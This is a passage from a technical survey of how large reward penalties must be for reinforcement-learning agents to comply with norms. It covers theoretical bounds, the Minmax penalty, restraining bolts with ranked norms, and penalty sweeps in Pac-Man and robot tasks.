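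We can check this formula from Massiani and colleagues against the bound of Thomas and colleagues. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, V_min = 0 and failure ten steps after the mistake (so k = 9), the formula gives 11.57, while the bound of Thomas and colleagues corresponds to a single penalty of 10.57. The two differ by exactly 1 because Massiani and colleagues let the agent collect one more reward on the step when it fails.

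The main practical difference is V_min, the least the agent can earn by safe means from any starting point. A higher V_min reduces the penalty needed to make the agent comply. If the agent can earn 5 points safely wherever it starts, the required penalty drops by about 5.5.

The simplest example is a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end. It gains 1 point per unit of time while falling, and it breaks when it hits the floor. Crossing the whole shelf takes 5 units of time and falling takes 1. Here the formula for p* gives the exact threshold, which depends on how far ahead the robot looks, measured by τ, the delay at which a reward has shrunk to about 37% of its value. The threshold is 59.2 for τ = 0.2 and 4.4 for τ = 1. If the fall took 5 units of time instead of 1, the threshold for τ = 1 would be about 295.

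A more far-sighted agent does not always need a smaller penalty. For τ = 100 the threshold rises again, to 5.9, because a far-sighted robot gives more weight both to the penalty and to the 5 points it loses by walking to the far end. Without discounting, the robot would lose 5 points by walking and earn 1 by falling, so the threshold would be 6.

Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one state where failure is already unavoidable leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For example, if the designer can tell when a car is going too fast to stop in time, a smaller penalty is enough at that moment than at the crash.

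The task reward can also raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues computed optimal policies for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite earned 1 point for being at rest at its target position, and nothing otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. When it instead earned 1 point for being near the right height at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because it could now earn points while moving too fast to avoid failure. A reward function that instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use required a penalty of 136, because even a safe satellite now lost points. A designer might add either kind of reward to help the agent learn, so a penalty that worked before such a change may be too small afterwards.

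These guarantees apply to exact optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues note that their argument no longer holds when a neural network estimates the values, because changing the estimate for a dangerous state can change the estimates for safe ones. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

### When chance plays a part

In a random environment, even a careful agent may break a norm by accident. We then have to compare each policy with the one that violates least, and divide its extra return by its *extra* violations. Suppose the courier can choose between a busy road, which earns 10 points but carries an 11% chance of a violation, and a quiet road, which earns 6 and carries a 1% chance. The threshold is 4/(0.11 − 0.01), or 40. If the busy road carried only a 2% chance, the threshold would be 400. The less the courier's choice affects the risk, the larger the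 penalty has to be. (A violation that nobody notices also weakens the deterrent, but that is a matter of enforcement and not of how often the courier breaks the norm.)

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their bound to random environments but do not test it. The designer chooses a risk limit ε, and an action counts as too dangerous if it leads to disaster with a probability of at least ε whatever the agent does afterwards. The extension assumes that after such an action, disaster follows within H steps with a probability of at least m. One of the resulting conditions on the penalty C has mγᴴ − ε in its denominator, so the method works only if mγᴴ is greater than ε. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and ε = 1%, C must exceed 1.24 if m is 50%, 27 if m is 5%, and 1,160 if m is 1.2%.

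If every action is either nearly safe or very dangerous, m can be far above ε, but it can't exceed ε if some action has a risk right at the limit. They also remark that m can never exceed ε, which would mean that the method never works, but this is too pessimistic.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, tackled random environments more directly. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe state, and look for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise its chance of ending in an unsafe state. They call this the Minmax penalty. It depends on two properties of the environment:

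- The diameter, L, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.
- The controllability, κ, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, we take the state where their chances differ most, and κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

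The size of the penalty is then

p = (r_max − r_min) × L / κ

or −r_min, if that is larger. Apart from that exception, this is the gain per violation again. An agent can't gain more than the full range of rewards on every step of the longest episode, and its extra risk is at least κ. As κ approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit.

In one example, an agent loses 1 point per step, the safe goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If the agent loses no more than that for entering the unsafe state, an optimal agent goes there to finish sooner. The formula gives a penalty of 1 × 2/1, or 2, which is exactly the threshold. In a random version of this example, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried leaving out each factor in turn. Using the diameter without the controllability gave the worst results.

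However, the theory has two flaws. Taken literally, the definition makes κ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as in any town with two legal routes, so it must be meant to cover only policies that differ in safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues are also wrong to claim that the optimal policy is unsafe under any smaller penalty, whatever the task reward. Suppose that in the example above the last step to the safe goal earns 10 points instead of losing 1. The formula then gives a penalty of 11 × 2, or 22, but the safe route is worth 9 points, so an optimal agent would take it even if the penalty were 1. The Minmax penalty is therefore better understood as a sufficient penalty that is sometimes also the smallest sufficient one.

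The theory also assumes that never finishing the task is infinitely bad, so an optimal agent won't stay at the depot to avoid penalties. If the task reward lacks this feature, the formula doesn't rule out that behavior.

### Estimating the penalty during training

Calculating L and κ requires knowing every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced them with a rough estimate that the agent makes as it learns. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest, or the lowest reward it has seen so far, whichever is lower. This amounts to setting κ to 1. In a random environment, accidents lower the estimates for states near unsafe ones, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest values and increases the penalty.

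The first test used a small grid with a goal, a wall and a pool of lava. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step and earned 1 for reaching the goal. As the probability that a random action would replace the agent's choice increased from 0 to 0.5, the agent settled on larger penalties and longer, safer routes. Its failure rate rose anyway, because it started next to the lava.

A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazards. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods that track collisions separately from reward and try to keep them below a limit. The robot with the learned penalty collided far less often than the others and still reached its goals, but it took longer routes and so earned less reward.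 The comparison with plain TRPO is weak evidence for the formula, because it may show only that a penalty of 1 was too small for this task.

Irrecoverable states may also cause problems for the estimate. If the agent repeatedly visits a state from which disaster is certain, its value estimate for that state approaches the penalty. The next penalty is this estimate minus the highest value, so the penalty grows as long as the highest value is positive. Without discounting, this growth stops only when the agent learns to avoid the state.

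The more important limitation for norms is that the 2023 theory covers only violations that end the episode. A courier who takes a forbidden shortcut usually goes on to deliver the parcel. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) instead penalize unsafe transitions, and set the penalty using only the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. They again report safe policies in complex control tasks. The method also treats all violations as equally serious, which makes the agent very cautious. They suggest scaling the penalty down for minor harms, so that breaking a vase carries a smaller penalty than hitting a baby. However, when several norms apply, the minimum penalty for one can depend on the penalties for the others.

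### When no finite penalty is enough

Each of these results depends on a limit on the gain per violation. No such limit exists if an agent can keep making its violations rarer without its gain falling at the same rate.

Suppose the courier can choose how tightly to cut a corner. A tighter cut saves more time but makes the van more likely to touch the pavement, which the norm forbids. If the chance of touching the pavement is ε, suppose the courier gains 4√ε points. With a penalty of p, the courier maximises 4√ε − pε by choosing ε = 4/p². A penalty of 10 reduces the chance of a violation to 4%, and a penalty of 100 reduces it to 0.04%. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, because the gain per violation is 4/√ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the gain were 4ε instead, the gain per violation would always be 4, so any penalty above that threshold would reduce the chance of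 a violation to zero.

Delay can have the same effect, because a violation far in the future counts for little. If the agent can profit from a mistake and postpone the resulting failure for as long as it likes, a long enough delay makes the mistake worthwhile whatever the penalty. Both deterministic results therefore assume a maximum delay. This assumption can fail in ordinary physical models. For example, a ball takes longer to roll off a hill the closer it starts to the exact top, and there is no upper limit on the time. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are often unrealistic in this respect, since a real system fails within some limited time.

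A designer may also want to allow a small amount of risk, but no penalty reliably keeps the agent within that limit. Suppose the original courier may take the shortcut on at most 10% of its trips. Any penalty other than 4 makes it take the shortcut either always or never. At exactly 4 the routes tie, so taking the shortcut on 10% of trips is optimal, but so is taking it on all of them. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor tool for tasks with a permitted level of risk.

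Finally, some algorithms deliberately keep the agent's behaviour random. With entropy regularisation, the agent earns a bonus for spreading its choices across many actions, which helps it explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty then eliminates violations completely. For the courier, the probability of taking the shortcut becomes

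1 / (1 + e^((p − 4)/α))

where α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. With α at 1, the courier takes the shortcut on half its trips if p is 4, on 27% if p is 5, and on 0.25% if p is 10. The most likely action, however, changes to the legal route as soon as p exceeds 4. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action in each state is the same as if violations were impossible. A designer can therefore train the agent with random behaviour and have it always take its most likely action once it is in use.

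In their tests on a grid with a cliff, a higher temperature also moved the agent's most likely path away from the edge. This path was longer, but the agent was less likely to fall if something disturbed its actions. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses a learning method of this kind, so even with a penalty above their bound, its random policy would sometimes choose an unsafe action.

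## How are penalties sized when several norms apply?

With a single norm, the penalty has to exceed the most that the agent can gain per violation. With several norms, each penalty also changes what the agent gains by breaking the others, so a designer can't size them one at a time. Take the courier again, which earns 10 points by the forbidden shortcut and 6 by the legal route. Suppose a contrary-to-duty obligation also applies: a courier that does take the shortcut must drive at walking pace, which lowers its earnings there to 7. Taking the shortcut costs p₁, and driving fast on it costs a further p₂. The totals are

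Shortcut at full speed: 10 − p₁ − p₂
Shortcut at walking pace: 7 − p₁
Legal route: 6

The penalty p₂ has to exceed 3 to make the courier slow down on days when the legal route is closed. The penalty p₁ then only has to exceed 1 to keep the courier off the shortcut on all other days, whereas it had to exceed 4 without the speed rule.

### How a restraining bolt charges for violations

The normative restraining bolt handles several norms by giving each its own penalty. It adapts an idea from De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, who paid an agent extra rewards for satisfying specifications written in temporal logic. (The name comes from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.)

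The bolt turns each norm's violation condition into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states according to what happens in the environment. When the automaton for norm i reaches its final state, the agent loses rᵢ points. The ban on entering dangerous areas needs only two states, because the automaton moves straight from its initial state to its final one when the merchant enters such an area. A norm with a deadline, such as visiting the market before sundown, needs a third, intermediate state. The automaton enters this state when the merchant is at home, returns to the initial state if the merchant reaches the market in time, and moves to the final state if the sun sets first.

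The agent needs the state of each automaton as well as its own position. Late in the afternoon, a merchant that has already visited the market can take its time, while one on the same square that hasn't been there yet is about to lose points. Q-learning can distinguish these situations only if the state records whether the merchant has visited the market. The bolt therefore adds the states of all the automata to the state of the environment.

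Neufeld and colleagues return the automaton to its initial state after each violation so that repeated violations are penalized separately. A condition such as "the merchant has entered a dangerous area at some point" stays true once the merchant has entered one. Without a reset, the automaton would stay in its final state and the merchant would keep losing points whatever it did. Entering a second dangerous area would add no penalty, so, as they note, the merchant would have no reason to avoid it.

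That reset doesn't suit a norm that applies over a period. Suppose a driver must keep the headlights on from dusk until dawn. If the automaton returned to its initial state after the first lapse, it would stay there until the next dusk, and the driver could leave the lights off all night and be penalized only once. For such norms, the bolt returns the automaton to its state just before the violation, so the duty stays in force and every further step without lights brings another penalty.

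A contrary-to-duty obligation, like the merchant's duty to hand over its goods, needs its own penalty for a related reason. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. If a designer combined both duties into one specification, the car behind would already have broken it, so slowing down would not reduce the driver's penalty.

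### Computing the penalties from a ranking

Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts in 2025 to avoid choosing penalties by trial and error. The designer only ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the penalties. They built on the method for computing a single ethical weight in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues had already extended that method to several ranked values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023).

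The algorithm looks for penalties that lead to what Neufeld and colleagues call a prioritised compliance policy. Such a policy minimises discounted violations in lexicographic order, starting with the highest-ranked norm. If the norms never conflict, the policy minimises violations of every norm at once.

To see how the algorithm works, suppose the courier must deliver medicine before noon and must not drive through pedestrian streets. The deadline ranks above the street rule. The only way out of the depot crosses one pedestrian street, and a customer who lives beyond a second one has an extra parcel that pays well.

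**1. Score each norm separately.** Every policy gets a task return and a number of violations for each norm. Ignoring discounting, the courier's main options are:

| Policy | Task return | Missed deadlines | Pedestrian streets crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross one street and deliver the medicine | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross both and deliver the medicine and the parcel | 16 | 0 | 2 |
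| Cross both but deliver only the medicine | 5 | 0 | 2 |

**2. Discard policies that could never be optimal.** The algorithm keeps only policies that have the highest total for at least one choice of positive penalties. These policies form part of the convex hull. The algorithm drops the policy in the last row of the table, because also delivering the parcel gives a higher total whatever the penalties are.

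Real environments have too many policies to list like this, so Neufeld and colleagues use convex hull value iteration, published by Barrett and Narayanan in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action, the best return the agent can get from there, and repeatedly updates it from the values of the next states. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that the convex-hull version instead stores a set of value vectors, which covers the best policy for every possible weighting. Each update combines the sets for all the actions available in the next states, accounting for the probability of each next state.

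In step 3, the algorithm applies the ranking. It rejects staying at the depot because that misses the deadline. Of the two remaining policies, it selects crossing one street as the target because that policy has fewer violations.

**4. Find the smallest penalties that make the target optimal.** Let a be the penalty for missing the deadline and b the penalty for crossing a pedestrian street. The target's total, 6 − b, must exceed the totals of the other policies by at least a small margin ε. This gives a linear program, which is a problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities:

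minimise a + b
subject to 6 − b ≥ −a + ε (better than staying at the depot)
and 6 − b ≥ 16 − 2b + ε (better than fetching the parcel)

With ε at 0.1, the parcel inequality requires b to be at least 10.1. The depot inequality then requires a to be at least 4.2.

**5. Train the agent.** The designer puts these penalties into an ordinary normative restraining bolt and trains the agent with Q-learning.

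In this example, the less important norm has the larger penalty. The extra parcel is worth 10 points, and only the penalty b discourages the courier from fetching it. The deadline's penalty, a, can be smaller because the courier also earns 6 points for delivering the medicine. Those points offset part of what the courier loses by crossing the first street, so a only has to cover the rest.

### The merchant's penalties

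Neufeld and colleagues applied the algorithm to three sets of norms for the merchant, two of which they had already used in 2024.

| Norms | Computed penalty | Chosen by hand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *Conflicting norms* | | |
| Reach the market by sundown (ranked higher) | 15.5 | – |
| Avoid dangerous areas (ranked lower) | 57.5 | – |
| *Contrary-to-duty obligation* | | |
| Avoid dangerous areas | 2.9 | 5 |
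| Hand over the goods if attacked there | 67.7 | 120 |
| *Prohibition with an exception* | | |
| Do not cut wood | 88.1 | 100 |

The penalties chosen by hand, through trial and error, were 14% to 77% larger than the computed ones. They were sufficient but higher than necessary, as one would expect when a designer raises a penalty until the violations stop.

In the case of conflicting norms, the merchant can't reach the market without crossing a dangerous area. Under the ban on dangerous areas alone, it circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms and the computed penalties, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market before sundown and avoided a second dangerous area where it could have gathered more goods.

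The lower-ranked norm has almost four times the penalty of the higher-ranked one. The paper doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably the same as in the courier's case. The merchant earns points by selling goods at the market, so the task reward already gives it a reason to go there. The second dangerous area leads to more goods, so the task reward works against the norm there.

The ban on dangerous areas has a penalty of 57.5 in this case but only 2.9 in the contrary-to-duty case. The likely explanation is that the obligation to hand over the goods does most of the work, like the rule about walking pace. A merchant that fights off the bandits loses 67.7 points, and a merchant that gives up its goods has little to gain from entering the area in the first place. (The comparison isn't exact, because in the contrary-to-duty case the experimenters forced the merchant to keep moving towards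 the market so that it wouldn't get stuck near home.)

The size of a penalty depends on what the agent could gain by breaking the norm, given the task reward and all the other penalties, so it does not measure how important the norm is. For example, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach its destination on a small grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy areas. Safety ranked above comfort, and comfort above reaching the destination. Running into a pedestrian scored −10 for safety, and driving over a bumpy area scored −10 for comfort. The algorithm returned a weight of 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, so the penalty was 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bump. Although the bump had the larger penalty and the less important norm, the trained car avoided both pedestrians and bumps and still reached its destination.

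These weights are sufficient but may not be the smallest possible. The linear program of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues minimises the weighted total of the target policy. The car's target policy earns 6 points for the task and scores 0 for both safety and comfort, so its total is 6 whatever the weights are, and the program has no reason to choose smaller ones. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the sum of the penalties instead.

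### Why a strict ranking always has matching penalties

The linear program can only succeed if some set of penalties makes the target policy optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a set always exists when the environment has finitely many states and actions. They start with only the task reward and the lowest-ranked norm, whose penalty has to exceed the highest gain per violation, as before. They then treat the weighted total of task reward and violations as the new task reward and repeat the argument for the next norm up, so that each penalty outweighs everything ranked below it.

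Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster studied the relationship between rankings and weighted sums in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983). For a linear program with ranked objectives, a weighted sum of the objectives has the same optimal solutions if the weights are far enough apart. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives the weights as powers of a sufficiently large number N, so the weights for three objectives are N², N and 1. How large N has to be depends on the problem.

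*On lexicographic approximations of integer programs* (2016) describes a simple way to set the weights when the quantities are whole numbers with known limits. Each weight is 1 plus the most that all the lower-ranked terms can add up to. If an agent can break each of three norms at most nine times, the weights are 1, 10 and 100. The weighted sum is then a three-digit number whose first digit is the number of times the agent broke the most important norm. A policy that breaks only that norm, and only once, scores 100, which is worse than the 99 scored by a policy that breaks each of the other two norms nine times.

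The drawback is that these weights grow exponentially with the number of terms. Even if an agent could break each norm only once, the weights would double at every rank, and the twentieth would be 524,288. Discounting and chance make the problem worse, because two policies' expected numbers of violations may then differ by much less than one.

Such weights are often much larger than necessary. They rank every pair of options correctly, but the designer only needs the right policy to score highest. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with four actions scored on three ranked values. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 select the right action, but so do weights of 4, 3 and 1. Equal weights would also work, because the action that is best on the highest-ranked value happens to have the highest total too.

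Large, widely spaced penalties do have one advantage over the smallest sufficient ones, which is that they are more robust. Suppose a cautious designer doubles the courier's penalties, from 4.2 to 8.4 for missing the deadline and from 10.1 to 20.2 for crossing a pedestrian street. The totals change as follows:

| Policy | Total with computed penalties | Total with doubled penalties |
|---|---|---|
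| Stay at the depot | −4.2 | −8.4 |
| Cross one street | −4.1 | −14.2 |
| Cross both streets | −4.2 | −24.4 |

The courier now stays at the depot and misses the deadline, breaking the more important norm, because the 6 points for delivering the medicine no longer make up the difference between the two penalties. Doubling only the penalty for pedestrian streets would have the same effect. Raising a penalty above the threshold does no harm in theory when there is only one norm, but it can when norms conflict. The merchant's penalties of 15.5 and 57.5 are probably just as sensitive to such changes, since the merchant's compliance with the higher-ranked norm also depends on the task reward.

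If the penalty for missing the deadline were 25 points instead of 4.2, the courier would still cross exactly one street, and doubling both penalties would not change this. The deadline penalty would outweigh the street penalty even without the task reward. A designer who is unsure about the task reward might therefore prefer penalties that follow the ranking, even though they are larger than necessary.

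The smallest penalties also leave little room for errors in learning. The courier's best policy beats the alternatives by only 0.1 points, so a trained agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could choose a worse policy. The designer can widen this gap by choosing a larger ε.

### What the calculation costs

Computing the two penalties for the merchant's conflicting norms took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. A laptop with 16 GB was enough for the other cases. This is a lot of computation for a small grid world, and Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements are high.

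The algorithm can require a lot of computation for two reasons. First, the automata multiply the number of states, so five norms with three-state automata can make the environment up to 243 times as large. Second, the convex hull can contain an enormous number of policies, because in the worst case every way of assigning actions to states is optimal for some set of penalties. In practice, the algorithm can skip combinations of states that the agent never reaches.

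Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how calculation time grows with the number of objectives in an artificial grid world that has one dimension for each objective. With seven positions along each dimension, the calculation took about 6 seconds for four objectives, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Nearly all of this time was spent computing the convex hull. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program each took less than a hundredth of a second.

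The designer can therefore change the ranking with little computation, because the convex hull stays the same and only the quick steps need repeating. Suspending a norm also takes little computation, although Neufeld and colleagues warn that the other penalties may then need recalculating. For example, if the merchant no longer had to hand over its goods, it would lose only 2.9 points for fighting its way through a dangerous area, which may well be too little to deter it.

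Neufeld and colleagues also tested a norm that changes during an episode. The merchant may not cut wood, but after 15 steps it gains permission to do so as long as it carries none. They changed the weights on the agent's learned Q-values instead of retraining it. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then cut no more. Changing the weights may not always work so well, because the Q-values describe what happens if the agent goes on to follow its old policy. With new weights, the agent can pick a better next action, but it may miss a plan that requires it to act differently for many steps.

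A more basic limitation is that convex hull value iteration requires the probability that each action will lead to each state. Q-learning is attractive partly because it doesn't need this information. The algorithm also selects the policy that the penalties should produce from the convex hull before it computes the penalties, so a designer who only wants a compliant agent in that one environment could use the policy directly. The penalties are more useful to somebody who sets the rules of an environment in which other people's agents will learn. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take this point of view, and look for small weights because they assume that the designer has to pay for the incentives.

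The method also takes the ranking as given, and a ranking can't cover every situation in which breaking a norm would be reasonable. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) proposes a version that derives norms from human values and allows a violation when those values justify it. When Neufeld and colleagues moved to neural networks for the bigger Pac-Man game, they went back to searching for penalties by experiment.

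## What happens to violations and task performance as the penalty is raised?

Calculating penalties from a ranking gives one set that works, while searching by experiment also shows how trained agents behave at many other penalty sizes. Neufeld and colleagues ran such a search in the bigger Pac-Man game, where the exact calculation would have been infeasible. With a single norm, raising the penalty reduced both violations and score until both levelled off. With two conflicting norms, raising the penalty for one too far led to more violations of the other.

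### How the search worked

The maze contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The scoring is the same as in the smaller game (200 points for eating a ghost, 500 for winning and −500 for getting caught), and each food pellet is worth 10 points. A perfect game scores 1,795 points, of which 800 come from eating both ghosts after each power pellet, so a player that eats no ghosts can score at most 995.

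The experimenters combined four norms into six sets. Two of the norms are the conflicting pair described earlier, the ban on eating ghosts and the higher-priority duty to eat one early in the game. The third is a permission to eat the blue ghost, and the fourth is a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for one turn after eating a ghost.

They first set penalties by hand to find out which algorithm suited each set of norms and how much training it needed. They then ran 100 trials per set with penalties between 50 and 5,000. A search program chose the penalties for each trial, using earlier results to concentrate on promising values. In each trial, they trained five agents and tested each one over 1,000 games. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search with training runs of that length takes roughly 2,500 core-hours.

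The best of 100 trials usually does well partly by luck, so Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents with that trial's penalties and tested each over 10,000 games. The final results below come from these agents.

### A single ban

For the ban on eating ghosts, the best-scoring penalty was 1,637, about eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth. The agent receives the points and the penalty at the same moment, so a penalty slightly above 200 should already outweigh the reward for eating a ghost on purpose. A larger penalty gives the agent more reason to avoid accidents, since an edible ghost can also wander into the player.

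The exact figure of 1,637 probably means little, however. Once the curves level off, penalties of quite different sizes produce nearly the same behaviour, and chance differences between training runs can determine which trial scores best.

The drop in score looks like a large loss of skill, but it is mostly income that the norm forbids:

| DQN agents, per game | Trained without norms | Trained with the ban |
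|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 3.71 | 0.009 |
| Average score | 1,490 | 869 |
| Points from ghosts (ghosts × 200) | 742 | 2 |
| Points from everything else | 748 | 867 |
| Games won | 84% | 93% |

The two rows that split the score are calculated from the published averages. Excluding points from ghosts, the compliant agents earned 119 more points per game. Most of that comes from their extra wins, because turning a loss into a win is worth 1,000 points and they won about 9% more of their games. Chasing ghosts is presumably risky, since they can become dangerous again before the player reaches them. Similarly, the PPO agents' score fell from 1,498 to 839, but their points from everything except ghosts rose from 770 to 838.

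An agent can also become too cautious. When the norms allowed the player to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game and scored 1,214, while PPO agents ate only 0.73 and scored 963. The difference in blue ghosts eaten accounts for nearly all of the difference in score. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. In that case, it would have attributed part of the penalty for eating orange ghosts to eating blue ones.

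### Two norms that conflict

When the ban and the duty apply together, the player has to break one of them to win. Raising the penalty for either norm generally reduced violations of that norm, but when the ban's penalty was too high, agents broke the duty more often. High penalties for either norm also lowered the score.

We can see why from a simplified version of the game, without discounting or accidents. Let p₁ be the penalty for eating a ghost and p₂ the penalty for missing the duty. The player's main options are then

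Eat one ghost and win: 1,195 − p₁
Eat no ghosts and win: 995 − p₂
Get caught at once: −500

Eating one ghost is better than eating none as long as the ban penalty, p₁, is less than p₂ + 200, where p₂ is the duty penalty. If p₂ is 1,000, the agent does better to fulfill the duty when p₁ is 1,100, but to ignore it when p₁ is 1,300. If p₁ is above 1,695 and p₂ is above 1,495, the best option is to lose immediately. A large part of the search range meets both conditions.

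The trained DQN agents also avoided both penalties in about half of their games by not getting far enough to incur either. They won only 18% of their games and scored 44 on average, compared with 909 for PPO. They ate a ghost in at most 9% of games and missed the duty in 41%. A player misses the duty by reaching 100 points without having eaten a ghost, so in the remaining half of the games the agents can't have reached 100 points.

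PPO agents ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, which is close to ideal because a player must eat at least one to fulfil the duty. They ate more than one in only 5.6% of games.

When the experimenters added the obligation to stand still after eating a ghost, they searched for penalties again. DQN agents trained with the new penalties won 77% of their games and scored about 856, even though the conflict remained. So DQN's earlier poor result probably came from the penalties used then rather than from the conflict.

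Larger penalties may not help when the agent can't work out what it did wrong. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of prepared features. Under the ban alone, these agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game and won 88% of the time. Under the duty alone they won 65%, although the best of them matched agents trained on features. No agents trained on conflicting sets of norms played well. The experimenters blame the delayed penalty, because the agent passes up a ghost early on but isn't penalized until its score reaches 100.

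### Choosing the best trial

To choose among the trials, the search needs a single number for each one. Neufeld and colleagues add up the average score, as a fraction of the maximum, and a compliance rate for each norm. The compliance rate is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and 0 if it breaks it as often as possible. For the duty to eat a ghost early and the ban on eating orange ghosts, the total is

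ζ = score / 1,795 + b × (compliance with the ban) + b² × (compliance with the duty)

The number b sets how much more each rank counts than the rank below it. A large enough b reproduces the strict ranking, much like the weights of 1, 10 and 100 in the earlier three-digit scheme. The experimenters used b = 10, which is small enough for a big improvement in the lower-ranked norm to outweigh a slight decline in the higher-ranked one.

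Suppose one agent misses the duty in 5% of games and eats 0.8 orange ghosts per game, while another misses it in 7% and eats 0.1. The most orange ghosts a player can eat is two, so their compliance rates for the ban are 0.6 and 0.95. If their scores are equal, the comparison is as follows:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| b = 10 | 95 + 6 = 101 | 93 + 9.5 = 102.5 |
| b = 100 | 9,500 + 60 = 9,560 | 9,300 + 95 = 9,395 |

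Under a strict ranking, the first agent would be better because it breaks the higher norm slightly less often, but the second agent is better when b is 10.

The trials' scores and violation rates don't depend on b, so Neufeld and colleagues could recalculate which penalties would come out best for any b without training more agents. Raising b improved compliance with the duty only marginally, while agents ate considerably more orange ghosts. Loosening the ranking by lowering b therefore gave much better compliance with the ban and only slightly worse compliance with the duty.

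The designer still has to decide how bad a violation is, but now does so by choosing b. A player can eat at most four ghosts per game, so under the ban on eating any ghost, with b at 10, each one eaten lowers ζ by 2.5, the same as losing about 4,490 points of score. If training always found the optimal policy and discounting made no difference, a penalty of 4,490 would do at least as well on this metric as any other. The best-scoring penalty was actually 1,637, which suggests either that the differences between large penalties were mostly noise or that the largest ones made learning harder.

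The search can also miss better penalties. For the set with the duty and the permission to eat blue ghosts, the experimenters retested DQN with an alternative pair of penalties. With the alternative, the agents missed the duty in 8% of games instead of 17% and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game instead of 0.21, while their score fell only from 1,223 to 1,182. On the metric with b = 10, the alternative gets about 103 and the original 92.

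Different penalties can lead to the same behaviour. When Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties for the merchant agent, they got different values from the ones they had calculated exactly, but the agent learnt the same policy.

### Curves from other tasks

The Pac-Man curves come from one maze, with penalties measured in that game's points, so they cannot show whether or where the curve for another task would level off. They also don't show what happens at penalties above 5,000. Many experiments test too few penalty sizes to answer these questions. For example, the 2026 paper *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* includes comparison agents trained with penalties of 1 and 1,000, but none with penalties in between.

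The most thorough sweep of penalty weights is in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), who trained PPO agents on eight simulated robot tasks. In four tasks the robot has to navigate while avoiding certain objects or areas, and in the other four it has to run forward without breaking a speed limit. For each task they trained ten agents at each of 25 fixed penalty weights from 0.1 to 10, or 2,000 agents in all.

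Violations fell as the weight rose in every task. Return also fell, except for small increases over short stretches in two tasks, which may be artefacts of smoothing. But the amount of return agents lost for a given reduction in violations varied a lot. In one task, agents could reduce their violation score to about 20 with little loss of return, but any further reduction led to a very large loss. In another, return fell at a roughly constant rate as violations fell. In a third, it fell steeply at first, then slowly, then steeply again.

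The right weight also differed between tasks, and small errors in setting it mattered. For one navigation task, Spoor and colleagues chose the weight that should have given a violation score of 25, but agents trained with it averaged 4.75. Results varied widely even between agents trained with the same weight.

The algorithm rescales its updates so that reward and violations have equal influence when the weight is 1. Violations have about 9% of the influence at a weight of 0.1 and about 91% at a weight of 10. This makes the weights easier to compare across tasks, but they don't correspond to a fixed number of points per violation, so they aren't comparable to Pac-Man's penalties.

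In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained PPO agents on six games based on the shooter *Doom*. They multiplied each violation by 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 and subtracted the result from the reward as a plain penalty.

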